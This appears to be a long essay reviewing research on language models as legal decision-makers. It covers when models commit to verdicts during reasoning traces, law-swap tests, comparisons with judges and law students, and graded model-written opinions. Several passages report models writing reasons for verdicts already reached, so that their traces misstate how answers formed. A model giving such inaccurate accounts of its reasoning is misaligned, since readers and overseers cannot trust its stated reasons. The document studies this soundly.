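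Some of the best evidence for it comes from Cox and colleagues, who replaced the model's reasoning with a string of dots. This changed the answer in at most 20% of the examples for 18 of their 20 combinations of model and task. Then they replaced the reasoning with a similar version that contained a mistake and implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the probes had been almost perfect, this changed the answer in 52% to 78% of examples. The models didn't need their own reasoning to reach the answer, but an argument against it often changed it. Cox and colleagues say the models held these answers "defeasibly". Similarly, a judge who has a hunch for Paul on Monday and drops it on Tuesday, after reading the barber's case, had a verdict in one sense but not in another.

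### Ninety-two invented criminal cases

Unlike disputes such as Ruth's, most of these questions have an answer that everyone would accept once they saw it. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz studied something closer to a contested case in a five-day project at the end of a course on AI safety research. They had a language model write 92 short criminal cases with ambiguous evidence, then had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, find each defendant guilty or innocent. They ran each case ten times, and in 18 cases the minority verdict came up at least three times.

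In those 18 cases, the verdict was not fixed before the trace began. The model's computation up to the first word of the trace is essentially the same in every run, and the runs then diverge because the program picks each word partly at random. If the same case ends in "guilty" four times and "innocent" six times, the verdict must have depended on something later, which could be an early sentence of the trace, a late one or the random choice of the final word. In the other 74 cases, at least eight of the ten runs agreed, so the verdict could have been fixed before the trace began.

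In one case, the police find 47 grams of cocaine in Steven Brooks's flat. The law presumes that anyone with more than 28 grams intends to sell it, unless they can show otherwise. Brooks says he uses a lot and bought in bulk for the discount. The researchers stopped the model's trace after every sentence and measured whether the model leaned towards "guilty" or "innocent". It leaned sharply towards guilty after a sentence about the quantity and the equipment in the flat, then moved back towards neutral after the next sentence, about Brooks's explanation that the scales were for a diet and the bags for food. In some cases, the leaning reversed partway through, and there were large shifts even in the last few sentences.

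This fits Dewey's description of a conclusion taking shape along with its premises better than it fits a hunch followed by an opinion. But the model may have been responding only to what it had just written, so that a sentence about scales moves it one way and a sentence about diets moves it back. Datta and colleagues smoothed away such flips because they seldom last. JeaniceK and colleagues did not report how often a late change was permanent, so their examples show that late reversals happen, but not that they are common.

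They also replaced single sentences in the traces of a larger model, Llama 70B, and let it continue from there to a new verdict. In the ambiguous cases, the sentences that most affected the verdict usually recalled facts of the case. Studies of mathematical reasoning had found that sentences about planning, or about doubting an earlier step, mattered most. Facts may matter more in criminal cases because there is little to calculate, and the model mainly has to choose which evidence to dwell on. Frank would probably have recognised this, since he thought verdicts depend mostly on what the judge makes of the evidence.

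### Learning from reasons written for known answers

Developers can also train a model in a way that encourages it to settle on an answer before it reasons. Suppose a developer has thousands of old disputes with their verdicts but no record of how anyone reached them. The developer can give a language model the facts and the verdict, ask for reasoning that leads from one to the other, and then train a second model to produce that reasoning, followed by the verdict, from the facts alone. In *STaR* (2022), Eric Zelikman and colleagues did something similar with questions that a model had got wrong. They gave the model the right answer as a hint and trained it on the reasoning it wrote, with the hint removed, a step they called "rationalization".

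The method is useful because it provides training examples for questions that a model cannot yet solve. The risk is that the first model never had to consider that Ruth might win. Knowing that she lost, it can bring in the butcher at once and mention the barber only to dismiss him. For facts $f$, verdict $v$ and reasons $r$, the probability of a particular set of reasons is

$$P(r \mid f) = \sum_v P(v \mid f)\,P(r \mid f, v).$$

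This equation holds for any collection of reasoned verdicts, but collections differ in how early the reasons depend on $v$. A writer who is still undecided may produce opening sentences that look much the same whoever wins, whereas one who already knows the verdict may favour the winner from the first sentence. The second model is trained to predict reasons written for a known verdict, and it can predict them better if it first guesses the verdict and then writes in support of it. It may therefore learn to rationalise, although nobody intended this and every verdict in the training data was correct.

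Court opinions may have the same effect. If Hutcheson was right about hard cases, many opinions are reasons written for known verdicts, and a model that learns to write like a judge may also learn to write reasons for a verdict already reached. This is an argument about what training rewards, and the effect could be small. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on the same disputes, one with reasons written before anyone knew the verdict and one with reasons written afterwards, and comparing their commitment points.

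Many reasoning models also go through training that rewards a trace when the final answer is correct. This encourages useful reasoning on questions the model can't answer without it. On questions the model can already answer, almost any trace will get the reward, so this training does little to make the trace an accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

### Early answers and stronger models

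An early answer may be well founded, like the quick ruling of a judge who has granted hundreds of divorces. A model processes the whole question before it starts to write, and a simple question, such as whether someone could have used an iPhone in 1945, leaves little to work out after that.

A stable answer can still be wrong, though. Datta and colleagues also used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, on which accuracy was only 5.2%. After smoothing, the answer never changed during the trace in 48.9% of cases. Even if these included every correct answer, more than four in ten of the questions had a wrong answer from beginning to end, which the reasoning neither produced nor corrected.

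It is unclear how far these findings apply to the strongest models. Most of the models studied are small, and all are open, because probes and steering require access to activations, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best systems. Boppana and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters on the same MMLU questions and found that the answer was generally easier to read at the start of the trace in larger models. Stronger models can probably answer more questions immediately. But people also give them harder problems, on which the answer may again come late, so we can't infer from this trend how often the best models decide before they reason.

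We can learn even less from it about contested cases, because a question can be easy to understand and still have good arguments on both sides. A user without access to activations could still test whether the trace affects the verdict in Ruth's case by running it a hundred times with a trace and a hundred times with an instruction to name the winner immediately. If Paul won nearly every time in both sets, the trace would probably make little difference to who wins. If he won 95 times without a trace and 60 times with one, the trace would be changing many of the verdicts, though not necessarily for the better.

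## What changes a language model's verdict

Segal and Spaeth explained justices' votes by their politics, and their critics suspected that the law also influenced those votes. To test whether the law influences a language model's verdict, an experimenter can replace the rule in Ruth's case and keep the facts, or keep the rule and change something that shouldn't matter, such as how likeable Ruth seems. In the experiments so far, large commercial models have mostly followed a clear rule when told to apply the law, while smaller open models often gave the same verdict under two laws that called for different ones. Models' verdicts have also changed with the wording of the question and with irrelevant facts about the people involved.

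### Replacing the law and keeping the facts

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They told each model to reason step by step, name the law it relied on, and finish with a verdict. Then they replaced the law in the question with an unrelated one, kept the facts the same, and ran the model again. Verdict-swap sensitivity is how often the verdict changes after this replacement.

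In an illustrative example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, and Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. The model first finds a violation of Article 8, then finds no violation of Article 3 on the same facts. The verdict should change with the law here, because reading someone's letters invades their privacy but does not amount to torture or inhuman treatment.

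The researchers used four collections of legal texts, and "law" means something different in each. The last column gives the range across models for the main pair of laws in each collection.

| Collection | What the model decides | What the researchers replaced | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECHR | Whether a state violated an article of the Convention | Article 8 with Article 3 | 31.0–58.6% |
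| SCOTUS | Whether a US Supreme Court opinion is about a given subject | Criminal procedure with economic activity | 30.0–76.7% |
| CaseHOLD | Which of five statements of a court's ruling fits a passage | The name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0–21.7% |
| ContractNLI | Whether a confidentiality agreement contains a given term | One term with another | 43.3–50.0% |

The models named the right law in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. This was easy, because the question contained the name and the instructions required them to repeat it. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that a law's name in the reasoning is poor evidence that the verdict depends on it. That seems right, because the name appears in nearly every output, whatever the verdict. But the percentages in the last column alone do not show that the models ignored the law.

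### When the verdict should stay the same

When a model gives the same verdict under both articles, we can be sure it made a mistake only if the articles require different answers. If the guards had also tortured the detainee, the state would have violated both articles, and "violation" would have been correct both times. If the complaint had been about a parking fine, "no violation" would probably have been correct both times.

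This matters for the confidentiality agreements because the right answers differed in only 12 of the 30. A model that made no mistakes would have changed its verdict in 40% of them. The models changed theirs in 43.3% to 50.0%, slightly more often than they should have.

For this reason, Sadhu and colleagues also looked at cases in which the right answers differ, so that a model must change its verdict to get both questions right. These are the rates for the five general-purpose models that they tested in this way on all three collections:

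| Model | ECHR | SCOTUS | ContractNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.4% | 46.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

A perfect model would score 100% here, and a model that gave the same answer to everything would score 0%. A model that tossed a coin for each answer would score about 50%, so the middling scores in the table don't show that a model half relies on the law.

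Ordinary mistakes also lower the score. Suppose a model answers each question correctly with probability $p$, and its mistakes on the two questions are independent. When the right answers differ, its verdict changes if it gets both right or both wrong, which happens with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Qwen3-8B correctly answered 76.7% of the original questions about confidentiality agreements. With $p = 0.767$, the formula gives 64%, close to the observed 66.7%. So occasional misreading could explain this result even if the model's answers always depended on the term in question.

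The errors in the Convention cases are harder to excuse. The same model answered 88.9% of the Article 8 questions correctly. With that accuracy on both articles, its verdict would have changed in about 80% of the cases where it should have, but it changed in only 48.1%. The comparison is rough, because Article 3 may be harder for the model and the two figures come from different samples, but it suggests that the model tends to reach the same verdict under both articles. Perhaps it responds to how badly the state treated someone and gives too little weight to which right is at issue. The realists, as Leiter describes them, similarly thought that judges respond mainly to the facts of the case.

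The Supreme Court results are probably less about legal reasoning. If an opinion is about either criminal procedure or economic activity, but not both, a model that answers yes to both or no to both has failed to identify the opinion's subject. The CaseHOLD test changes only the name of a precedent, so a lawyer who could work out the right ruling from the surrounding passage would choose the same one after the name became "Doe v. Roe". The low rates there could mean that the models ignored the precedent, or just that they didn't need its name.

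### Thirty cases per model

Most of these percentages come from about thirty cases, so a single case can move a result by more than three percentage points. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict in 33.3% of the main Convention cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.8% to 51.9%. Sadhu and colleagues compared every pair of the six models they ran on these cases and found a nominally significant difference for only two of the fifteen pairs. Neither difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. We can't use these figures to determine which model follows the law best, but they are much better evidence that the models name the law more reliably than they change their verdicts when they should.

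Some verdicts would have changed even if the law had stayed the same. When the researchers reworded the Article 8 question without altering its meaning, 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts changed. Replacing the article changed more verdicts for every model, so the models seem to have been responding to the law and not just to new wording. The researchers also replaced the article with a placeholder that had no legal standing, which changed 10.0% to 51.7% of verdicts. This test is a less useful measure of random instability, because a state can't violate an article that doesn't exist. A perfect model would presumably switch to "no violation" in every case where it had found a violation, which would be half the sample.

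The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, did not clearly do better than the smaller ones. It changed its verdict in 40.0% of the Convention cases, midway in the smaller models' range, and in 76.7% of the Supreme Court cases, the highest rate of any model. A 14-billion-parameter model trained specifically in legal reasoning was no more sensitive to the law overall than the general-purpose models, although Sadhu and colleagues had to reconstruct it from partly published materials.

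### Naming the law before or after the commitment point

Sadhu and colleagues also asked when each verdict formed. At the end of every sentence, they estimated from the model's activations which verdict it favoured, using the model's own mechanism for choosing the next word instead of a separately trained probe. They used these estimates to find the commitment point, where the model settled on a verdict, and compared it with the first place where the model named the law.

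None of the models committed to a verdict before naming the law, but the experiment's design made that result almost inevitable. The models usually repeated the name of the law in their first sentence, as instructed, and the researchers took their first reading at the end of a sentence. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models reverse Hutcheson's method, in which the legal category comes last. The researchers acknowledge that a model that had settled on a verdict before writing anything could have produced the same result.

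They also counted how often a model named the law again at or after its commitment point. The results don't show that a model that keeps naming Article 8 depends on it more. In the main Convention cases, Qwen3-14B named the article again in 70.0% of its outputs and changed its verdict in 31.0%, while Llama-3.1-8B named it again in 33.3% and changed its verdict in 58.6%. Llama-3.3-70B, which often changed its verdict in the Supreme Court cases, named the law again in only 10.0% of them. Repeating a law's name is different from using the law, which a model can do without naming it again.

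Sadhu and colleagues suggest that the models first restate the law as a formality and then decide mostly from patterns in the facts. They call this a hypothesis, though it would fit the Convention results. To test it directly, researchers would have to alter how the model represents the law partway through its reasoning and see whether the verdict changes.

### Federal judges and a war-crimes appeal

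Researchers have tried a similar experiment on real judges, although each judge could decide the case only once. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested how much judges respond to precedent and how much to sympathy. They recruited 32 US federal judges, who each spent 55 minutes on a lightly modified appeal from an international tribunal. The lawyers' fictitious briefs concentrated on one easily understood point of law. The researchers created four versions of the case by independently varying a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic.

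The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which the judges upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors the researchers surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but did not mention the defendants' traits.

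This is far better evidence for the hunch theory's account of opinions than anything Hutcheson or Frank offered, because it does not depend on judges' memories. As a group, the judges left out of their reasons something that apparently influenced their verdicts. But we can't say which of them rationalised, because each judge saw only one defendant and many would presumably have reached the same verdict about the other. Nor can we tell from their reasons whether the judges noticed their sympathy and concealed it or never noticed it.

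About sixteen judges decided each defendant's case, so the gap rests on roughly seven verdicts. The experiment could also have missed a moderate effect of the precedent. Since the precedent was weak, a judge who gave it little weight was not necessarily disregarding the law.

The finding about sympathy did not hold up in a larger experiment. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. They varied the law, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a precise rule or a vaguer standard. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. The judges in the first experiment may have been reacting to something particular to war crimes, or the effect may have been smaller than it looked.

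### GPT-4o and the law students

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war-crimes appeal to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. (This is the law professor Eric Posner, not the judge Richard Posner.) The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's verdicts, but the sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not, which was the opposite of the result with the judges. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting it to behave more like a human judge, but none worked, and they concluded that it was a formalist judge.

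Law students had already reacted to the case much as GPT-4o did. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 31 federal judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The students followed the law and showed little sign of sympathy. They also read the documents differently from the judges and wrote different reasons. One explanation is that law schools reward students for finding and applying the relevant authority, while judges spend years deciding what happens to people. If so, following the precedent in this experiment could show either greater respect for the law or less experience of judging. Posner and Saran think that which of these makes a better judge is a question for legal philosophy more than for AI research.

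GPT-4o is an old model, but later ones seem to behave similarly when the law is clear. In a follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used Klerman and Spamann's accident case, in which the judge must first decide which place's law applies. According to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's summary of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, the AI models applied the governing rules with complete consistency and without mistakes, whereas the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

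A perfect score is impressive when the law gives one answer, but harder to interpret when the law is a standard, such as a duty to apply the law of the place with the closest connection to the accident. A judge who departs from the expected answer may then be using the discretion the standard gives her. Ruth's case is closer to one governed by a standard, because nobody has written down whether a market stall counts as a bakery.

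### Telling a model to follow law or justice

Courts sometimes have to choose between the result a rule requires and the one that seems fair. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash make this choice, and compared them with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. They ran six experiments with short written cases and collected about 50,000 decisions.

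When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their verdicts and their reasons. When told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. The human participants tended to balance the rule against the fairness of the result.

In one version of Ruth's case, an old precedent allows market stalls and Paul is close to ruin. A model told to follow the law would let Ruth keep her stall, and the same model told to do justice would probably close it. Wasserstrom's procedures of precedent and equity gave the same two verdicts. The person who writes the instruction chooses between these verdicts, and Ruth may never hear about that choice.

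Katz and Zamir changed the kind of standard the models should use, but not the content of a particular moral principle. A more direct test would give a model a written policy, such as "a seller may compete if she needs the income", and then replace it with "a seller may not compete, even if she needs the income". If the verdict matched the policy each time, the model would be sensitive to the principle's content. If the verdict changed only when the word "justice" replaced "law", the model might be responding to a general cue about how a strict or kind judge should sound.

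Providing precedents had little effect on the models in Katz and Zamir's cases, which appears to contradict Posner and Saran's finding that a precedent strongly affected GPT-4o in the war-crimes appeal. Perhaps the short cases already stated a clear rule, so a precedent added nothing, whereas in the appeal the precedent was one of the main reasons to prefer one side. If so, a model's sensitivity to precedent depends on the kind of case.

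### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

Models look much less like reliable formalists when a dispute depends on the meaning of an everyday word. One American case raised the question of whether a contractor's installation of an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under his insurance policy. A federal appeals judge asked language models what the word ordinarily means and described doing so in his opinion, though the outcome of the case did not depend on the answer.

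In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewording a question changes a model's verdict. They gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes and asked about each in nine ways, for example by putting "no" before "yes", or by asking whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. The nine questions had the same content, so a model with a settled view would have given the same verdict each time. All nine verdicts matched in nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

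Part of this comes from answering habits that have little to do with the meaning of words. A model that always answers "yes", or chooses option A when it gets a list, would find the customer covered under five of the nine wordings and not covered under the other four, because "yes" sometimes means "covered" and sometimes "not covered". One of the smallest models split its answers five to four in 129 of the 138 disputes, so it may well have been doing something like this. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, did much better, but it still gave the same verdict under at least eight wordings in only 68 disputes, about half.

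None of these models had special training in reasoning, and current models would probably handle the double negatives better. But the law review article *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about experiments by scholars who recommend language models for interpreting legal texts, calling the results brittle and often arbitrary. It also objects that even a perfectly stable answer might not measure what the scholars want to know. A model could answer "not a bakery" every time even if people in Ruth's town use the word differently.

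The wording of the question is therefore one of the first things to vary when asking a model to decide Ruth's case. If "Did Ruth break her promise?" and "Did Ruth keep her promise?" produce different winners, there is little point in asking whether the butcher or the barber influenced the verdict.

### Irrelevant facts about the people involved

Sympathy didn't affect GPT-4o's decision in one appeal, but that doesn't mean that models ignore legally irrelevant traits in general. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models versions of short cases that differed in one detail about a person or company. She collected ten valid answers to each version where she could.

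The largest effect was in an employment discrimination case. When the employer was a prestigious firm, the models awarded the employees between 1.6 and 3.0 times as much money as when it was an ordinary company. In Liu's benchmark from human decisions, the ratio is about 3. But prestige may be somewhat relevant here, because a model might assume that a prestigious firm pays higher salaries, so its employees lost more, or that deterring a rich company takes a larger award. An average of ten awards could also easily shift by chance, since Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

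Other details mattered less. In a case about stealing from patients, DeepSeek V3.1 sentenced a doctor to about a year more than a receptionist. For the other three models that gave usable answers, the difference was about three months or less, and not always in the same direction. An expert witness from Yale also influenced the models less than it did human jurors. However, every model rated a student as more moral when a classmate broke the student's iPad than when the classmate returned it intact, and in four of the five models this effect was larger than in people. This was a rating of character rather than a verdict, but Frank would have pointed out that a judge who thinks better of a victim may also believe her more readily.

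*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, as jurors. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, different defendants for each case, and twelve jurors whose politics ranged from −5 (most conservative) to +5 (most liberal). A practising lawyer reviewed the cases. Twenty models played the jurors, producing about 432,000 decisions.

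Wu found that the politics assigned to a simulated juror strongly affected how serious a crime the model convicted the defendant of. Simulated jurors were also generally harsher towards defendants with backgrounds opposite to their own and more lenient towards those with similar backgrounds. An emotional statement by the defendant made less difference. It left the verdict's severity unchanged in 68% to 86% of decisions, depending on the model, and made the average verdict slightly more severe for 15 of the 20 models. Some of the changes could be random.

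These results measure how well models can play partisan jurors, not whether the models are partisan themselves. If a prompt describes a liberal law-firm assistant who is likely to emphasise defendants' rights, a competent model should reach the verdicts such a person might reach. The finding matters more for lawyers who rehearse trials with simulated jurors, because the simulated verdicts may reflect stereotypes of how liberals and conservatives vote.

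### What could count as a model's attitude

The attitudinal model treats a justice's values as stable and her own. The political views that a prompt assigns to a language model are neither, because the user can replace them with one sentence. A closer counterpart to a justice's values is a tendency that appears unprompted across many cases and persists when the wording changes.

To count as an attitude, a model's tendency would also have to depend on the content of the cases. In the insurance experiment, one version of Llama-8B found all 138 customers not covered when Purushothama and colleagues asked the basic yes-or-no question. The tendency is very stable, but it would be odd to call it a pro-insurer attitude, since the model might say "no" just as often if "no" favoured the customer.

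GPT-4o's treatment of contracts looks more like an attitude. According to *AI and the Law*, a summary of Katz's research, people sometimes waive their contractual rights or share the loss when the other side is in real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared losses in such experiments, and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally right. If it decided Ruth's case the same way, it might enforce her promise even if she were the one close to ruin.

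Models may differ from one another in this respect, as justices do. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner argues that choosing a language model has become an exercise of legal judgment. He works for a company that sells legal software, so he has some interest in persuading lawyers that the choice matters. His argument concerns an old dispute about whether a contract is a promise one ought to keep or an option to perform or pay. If one model treats Ruth's promise as morally binding and another treats it as something she may pay to get out of, whoever picks the model has partly decided what Ruth will have to do.

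Researchers could test this as Segal and Cover tested justices, using models' answers to general questions in place of newspaper editorials. They would ask many models about promises, hardship and competition, then check whether the answers predict the models' verdicts in cases that don't mention these ideas. A strong correlation would give "attitude" a definite meaning without requiring anyone to decide whether models have values the way people do.

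A shared model's attitude would also affect more cases than any judge's could. Katz and Zamir found that the models' verdicts varied much less than people's. Less variation is usually good, because Ruth's fate should not depend on which court hears her case. But if every court consulted the same model, and it leaned too far towards strict enforcement, there would be no lenient judges elsewhere whose decisions might expose the mistake.

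### Following a rule or repeating a pattern

When a model changes its verdict because a precedent has changed, it may be applying the precedent as a rule. Or it may have learned from thousands of opinions that courts which cite a case like this one usually uphold the decision. Either would produce the result that Posner and Saran observed.

Posner leans towards the second possibility. He says that language models learn the "official story" of the law, the formal reasons in judicial opinions, and have no access to the motives behind them. In Spamann and Klöhn's experiment, the judges' verdicts varied with the defendant, but their written reasons discussed the precedent. A model trained on texts like these would learn that precedents matter and that the defendant's charm does not. GPT-4o's verdicts in the appeal were closer to the judges' reasons than to the judges' verdicts.

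The training method that Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *JPO* shows how a developer can reward association while trying to teach legal reasoning. The method teaches models to predict judgments in Chinese criminal cases by extracting the facts, finding the statute, determining the charge and setting the sentence. A stronger model writes examples of this reasoning for the first stage of training. The second stage rewards the model for correct predictions, for including all four steps, and for steps that fit together. Kang and colleagues report that the method improved both the predictions and the quality of the reasoning on three collections of Chinese cases.

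To judge whether a statute fits the facts, the method uses a simple statistical program that has learned which facts usually accompany which statutes. For a statute $a$ and facts $f_1, \dots, f_n$, it calculates

$$P(a \mid f_1,\dots,f_n) \propto P(a)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(f_i \mid a).$$

Suppose a man enters a shop at night, takes some phones and sells them, and that ten details of the case are each twice as common in thefts as in robberies. He also threatened the guard with a knife, which is a hundred times as common in robberies as in thefts. If thefts and robberies are equally frequent overall, the program puts the odds of theft at $2^{10}$ to 100, or about ten to one. A lawyer would say the threat makes it robbery, however much the rest resembles a theft. The program multiplies the ratios for all the details together and cannot treat any one detail as decisive.

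The reward for predicting the correct charge counteracts this, so a model trained like this could still learn that threats matter. Kang and colleagues call their rewards proxies that do not fully capture why certain facts satisfy a statute or why a neighbouring charge doesn't apply. Legal experts' ratings of the reasoning correlated fairly well with the rewards, at 0.64 to 0.72, but the typical charge is the right one in most cases, so the correlation could be good even if the model fails in unusual cases. The informative test is to change only the decisive fact, for example by removing the knife, and see whether the charge changes from robbery to theft. A second useful test is to change a vivid but legally irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the man's coat, and check that the charge stays the same.

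Hart tests whether a judge follows a rule by looking at her conduct across many cases, and the same test can be applied to a model. A model that kept to a rule even when sympathy favoured the other side would meet part of his standard, however it had acquired the habit. Law students also learn from examples, and we don't conclude from this that they can't follow rules.

The harder test is a rule that cannot have been in the model's training data. We could tell the model that in Ruth's town a seller's promise binds her only on weekdays, so a Saturday stall is allowed, and then reverse the rule so that the promise binds her only at weekends. No court has decided such a case, so the model can't work out who should win from past verdicts about bakers and butchers. If Ruth won under the first rule and lost under the second, across many rewordings and whether or not she was likeable, we could reasonably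 say that the model was following the rule. If Paul won both times because sellers of businesses usually lose disputes over such promises, the model would only have been repeating the usual outcome.

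## Whether a model's stated reasons support its verdict

Suppose a language model gives a verdict for Paul and writes two pages of reasons. By Wasserstrom's standard, the verdict is justified if the reasons satisfy his two-level procedure, even if the model had reached the verdict before writing them. How much this helps Ruth depends on how much of the reasoning someone can check.

### What a reader can check

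A lawyer with the case file and a law library can look for several kinds of error without any access to the model:

| What the reader checks | An error she might find in the opinion for Paul |
|---|---|
| The sources are real and support the point | No court ever decided a case about a butcher's van |
| The rule is the correct one | The opinion relies on a statute that took effect after Ruth signed |
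| The facts match the file | The opinion states that Ruth rented a shop |
| The conclusion follows | The opinion calls the promise unreasonably long and then enforces it |
| The opinion answers the other side | The opinion never mentions the barber |

Linna and Linna (2025) argue in *Judicial Requirements for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that a model fit for judicial use must select the correct legal framework, build sound arguments from recognised sources, deal with ambiguity and gaps in the law, evaluate evidence reliably, and respect procedural fairness. Their account shows that some of the checks in the table are hard. To find the correct rule, the reader may have to work out which country's law applies, which version was in force at the time, and whether a special statute overrides a general one. To check a precedent, she has to separate the reasons that decided the case from the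 court's passing remarks, though courts don't label either.

Facts are even harder to check. A reader can confirm that Paul's cousin testified, but she can't tell from the opinion whether he was honest. The evidence may also leave it unclear whether Paul lost any customers to the stall. A court then applies the burden of proof, which determines who loses when nobody has proved a fact. Models are often overconfident, so Linna and Linna worry that a model will decide on weak evidence instead of recognising that a point is unproven. A reader could catch this with the case file, but might miss it with only the opinion.

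A reader can't detect some faults from the text alone. For example, the text doesn't show whether the model would have decided for Ruth if the user hadn't mentioned being Paul's brother, or whether it could have written two equally good pages for her. To find out, someone has to run the model again.

### Law students grade GPT-5.4

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues graded a model's written reasons separately from its verdicts. They gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, the facts of recent European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. In such cases, the Court asks whether the state interfered with someone's expression and, if so, whether the interference was allowed by law, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. The model had to write an assessment and predict whether the Court found a violation.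 It also received a list of the precedents the Court had cited, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could find them.

Three senior law students, supervised by an expert, graded the assessments with the Court's own reasoning beside them. They recorded whether each of the four steps was present, scored how comprehensive it was from 1 to 5 (or 0 if it was missing), and scored how concise the whole assessment was. Three other language models graded by the same criteria. The researchers compared a prompt with no guidance on method, a prompt containing an expert's description of the four steps, and a prompt for which the model first worked out the steps from the Court's official guide. The results cover 22 cases:

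| Prompt | Steps present (students) | Comprehensiveness (students) | Comprehensiveness (models) | Verdict matched the Court's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96% | 3.95 | 3.61 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 100% | 4.45 | 4.13 | 77% |
| Steps from the guide | 99% | 4.22 | 4.00 | 77% |

The Court found a violation in 77% of these cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have done as well as GPT-5.4 did with either kind of guidance. Without guidance, the model got one more case right.

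Well-graded assessments were hardly more likely than poorly graded ones to reach the Court's verdict. Across 60 assessments, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct verdict was 0.08. The average grade was 4.27 when the model agreed with the Court and 4.20 when it didn't. Raina and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for the quality of reasoning. The converse matters more to someone reading a model's opinion, who would learn little from the quality of its reasoning about whether its verdict is correct.

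This is less surprising than it sounds, because comprehensiveness measures how fully the model discussed each step, and a full discussion can still reach the wrong result. Disagreeing with the Court is also not always a mistake, since the facts may support either result. The study could also easily have missed a modest connection because it had so few cases and most grades were near the top of the scale.

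The grades are unreliable. Two students usually scored comprehensiveness within a point of each other, but their agreement was only 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Raina and colleagues attribute this to the scores being high and so varying little. The model graders agreed with one another more, at 0.41, but their scores correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues therefore warn against replacing human graders with models.

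The warning is sensible, but these correlations are weaker evidence for it than they look. If one student's scores have reliability $r$, the average of three students' scores has reliability

$$\frac{3r}{1+2r}.$$

With $r = 0.09$, this is about 0.23. Even a perfect grader's scores would then have an expected correlation with the students' average of only about $\sqrt{0.23}$, or 0.48, so noise in the students' grades may partly explain the low correlations.

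The comments on individual cases are more informative. In *Tergek v. Türkiye*, the authorities had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. The Court accepted that this had a basis in Turkish law, which neither party disputed. It also found the restriction proportionate, because people could hide messages in a large bundle of pages and staff could not reasonably check them all. With the expert's steps in its prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote that its analysis "strongly supports a finding that the interference was not lawful". An unlawful interference would have violated the Convention and settled the case, but the model neither drew nor rejected that conclusion before going on to the next step. It also relied on a lower Turkish court's ruling that Turkey's Constitutional Court had overturned. The facts given to the model did not mention that the parties agreed about lawfulness, but a reader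 can see from its text alone that it left the question unresolved.

GPT-5.4 did well on the more clerical checks. It never cited a nonexistent paragraph of the facts, and it found 81% to 86% of the available paragraphs that the Court relied on. It cited too many paragraphs overall, about 21 per case compared with the Court's 13. Its more serious faults were vague conclusions and a shallow treatment of whether the restriction was proportionate. A judge has to take a position in these parts of an opinion, and a quick reader may miss the faults because every expected heading is there.

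### Reasoning with the case law at hand

The model might have reasoned better with access to the Court's case law. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested this in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, using 13 recent decisions of the same Court on freedom of assembly and seven models, counting GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort as two. Each model wrote a judgment from a short summary of the facts, with varying amounts of help. The extra material came from the Court's guide, which summarises its precedents, rather than from the full judgments.

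The graders were all language models. They scored each judgment on eight criteria, which made up 85% of the final score:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Analytical depth | 16% |
| Use of precedent | 16% |
| Methodological rigour | 13% |
| Legal accuracy | 10% |
| Transparency about sources | 9% |
| Coherence of the argument | 9% |
| Grounding in the facts | 7% |
| Professional presentation | 5% |

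Automatic comparisons of the texts supplied the remaining 15%. Averaged over the seven models, the results were:

| Help the model received | Verdict matched the Court's | Reasoning score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 0.64 |
| Outline of the legal test | 75% | 0.64 |
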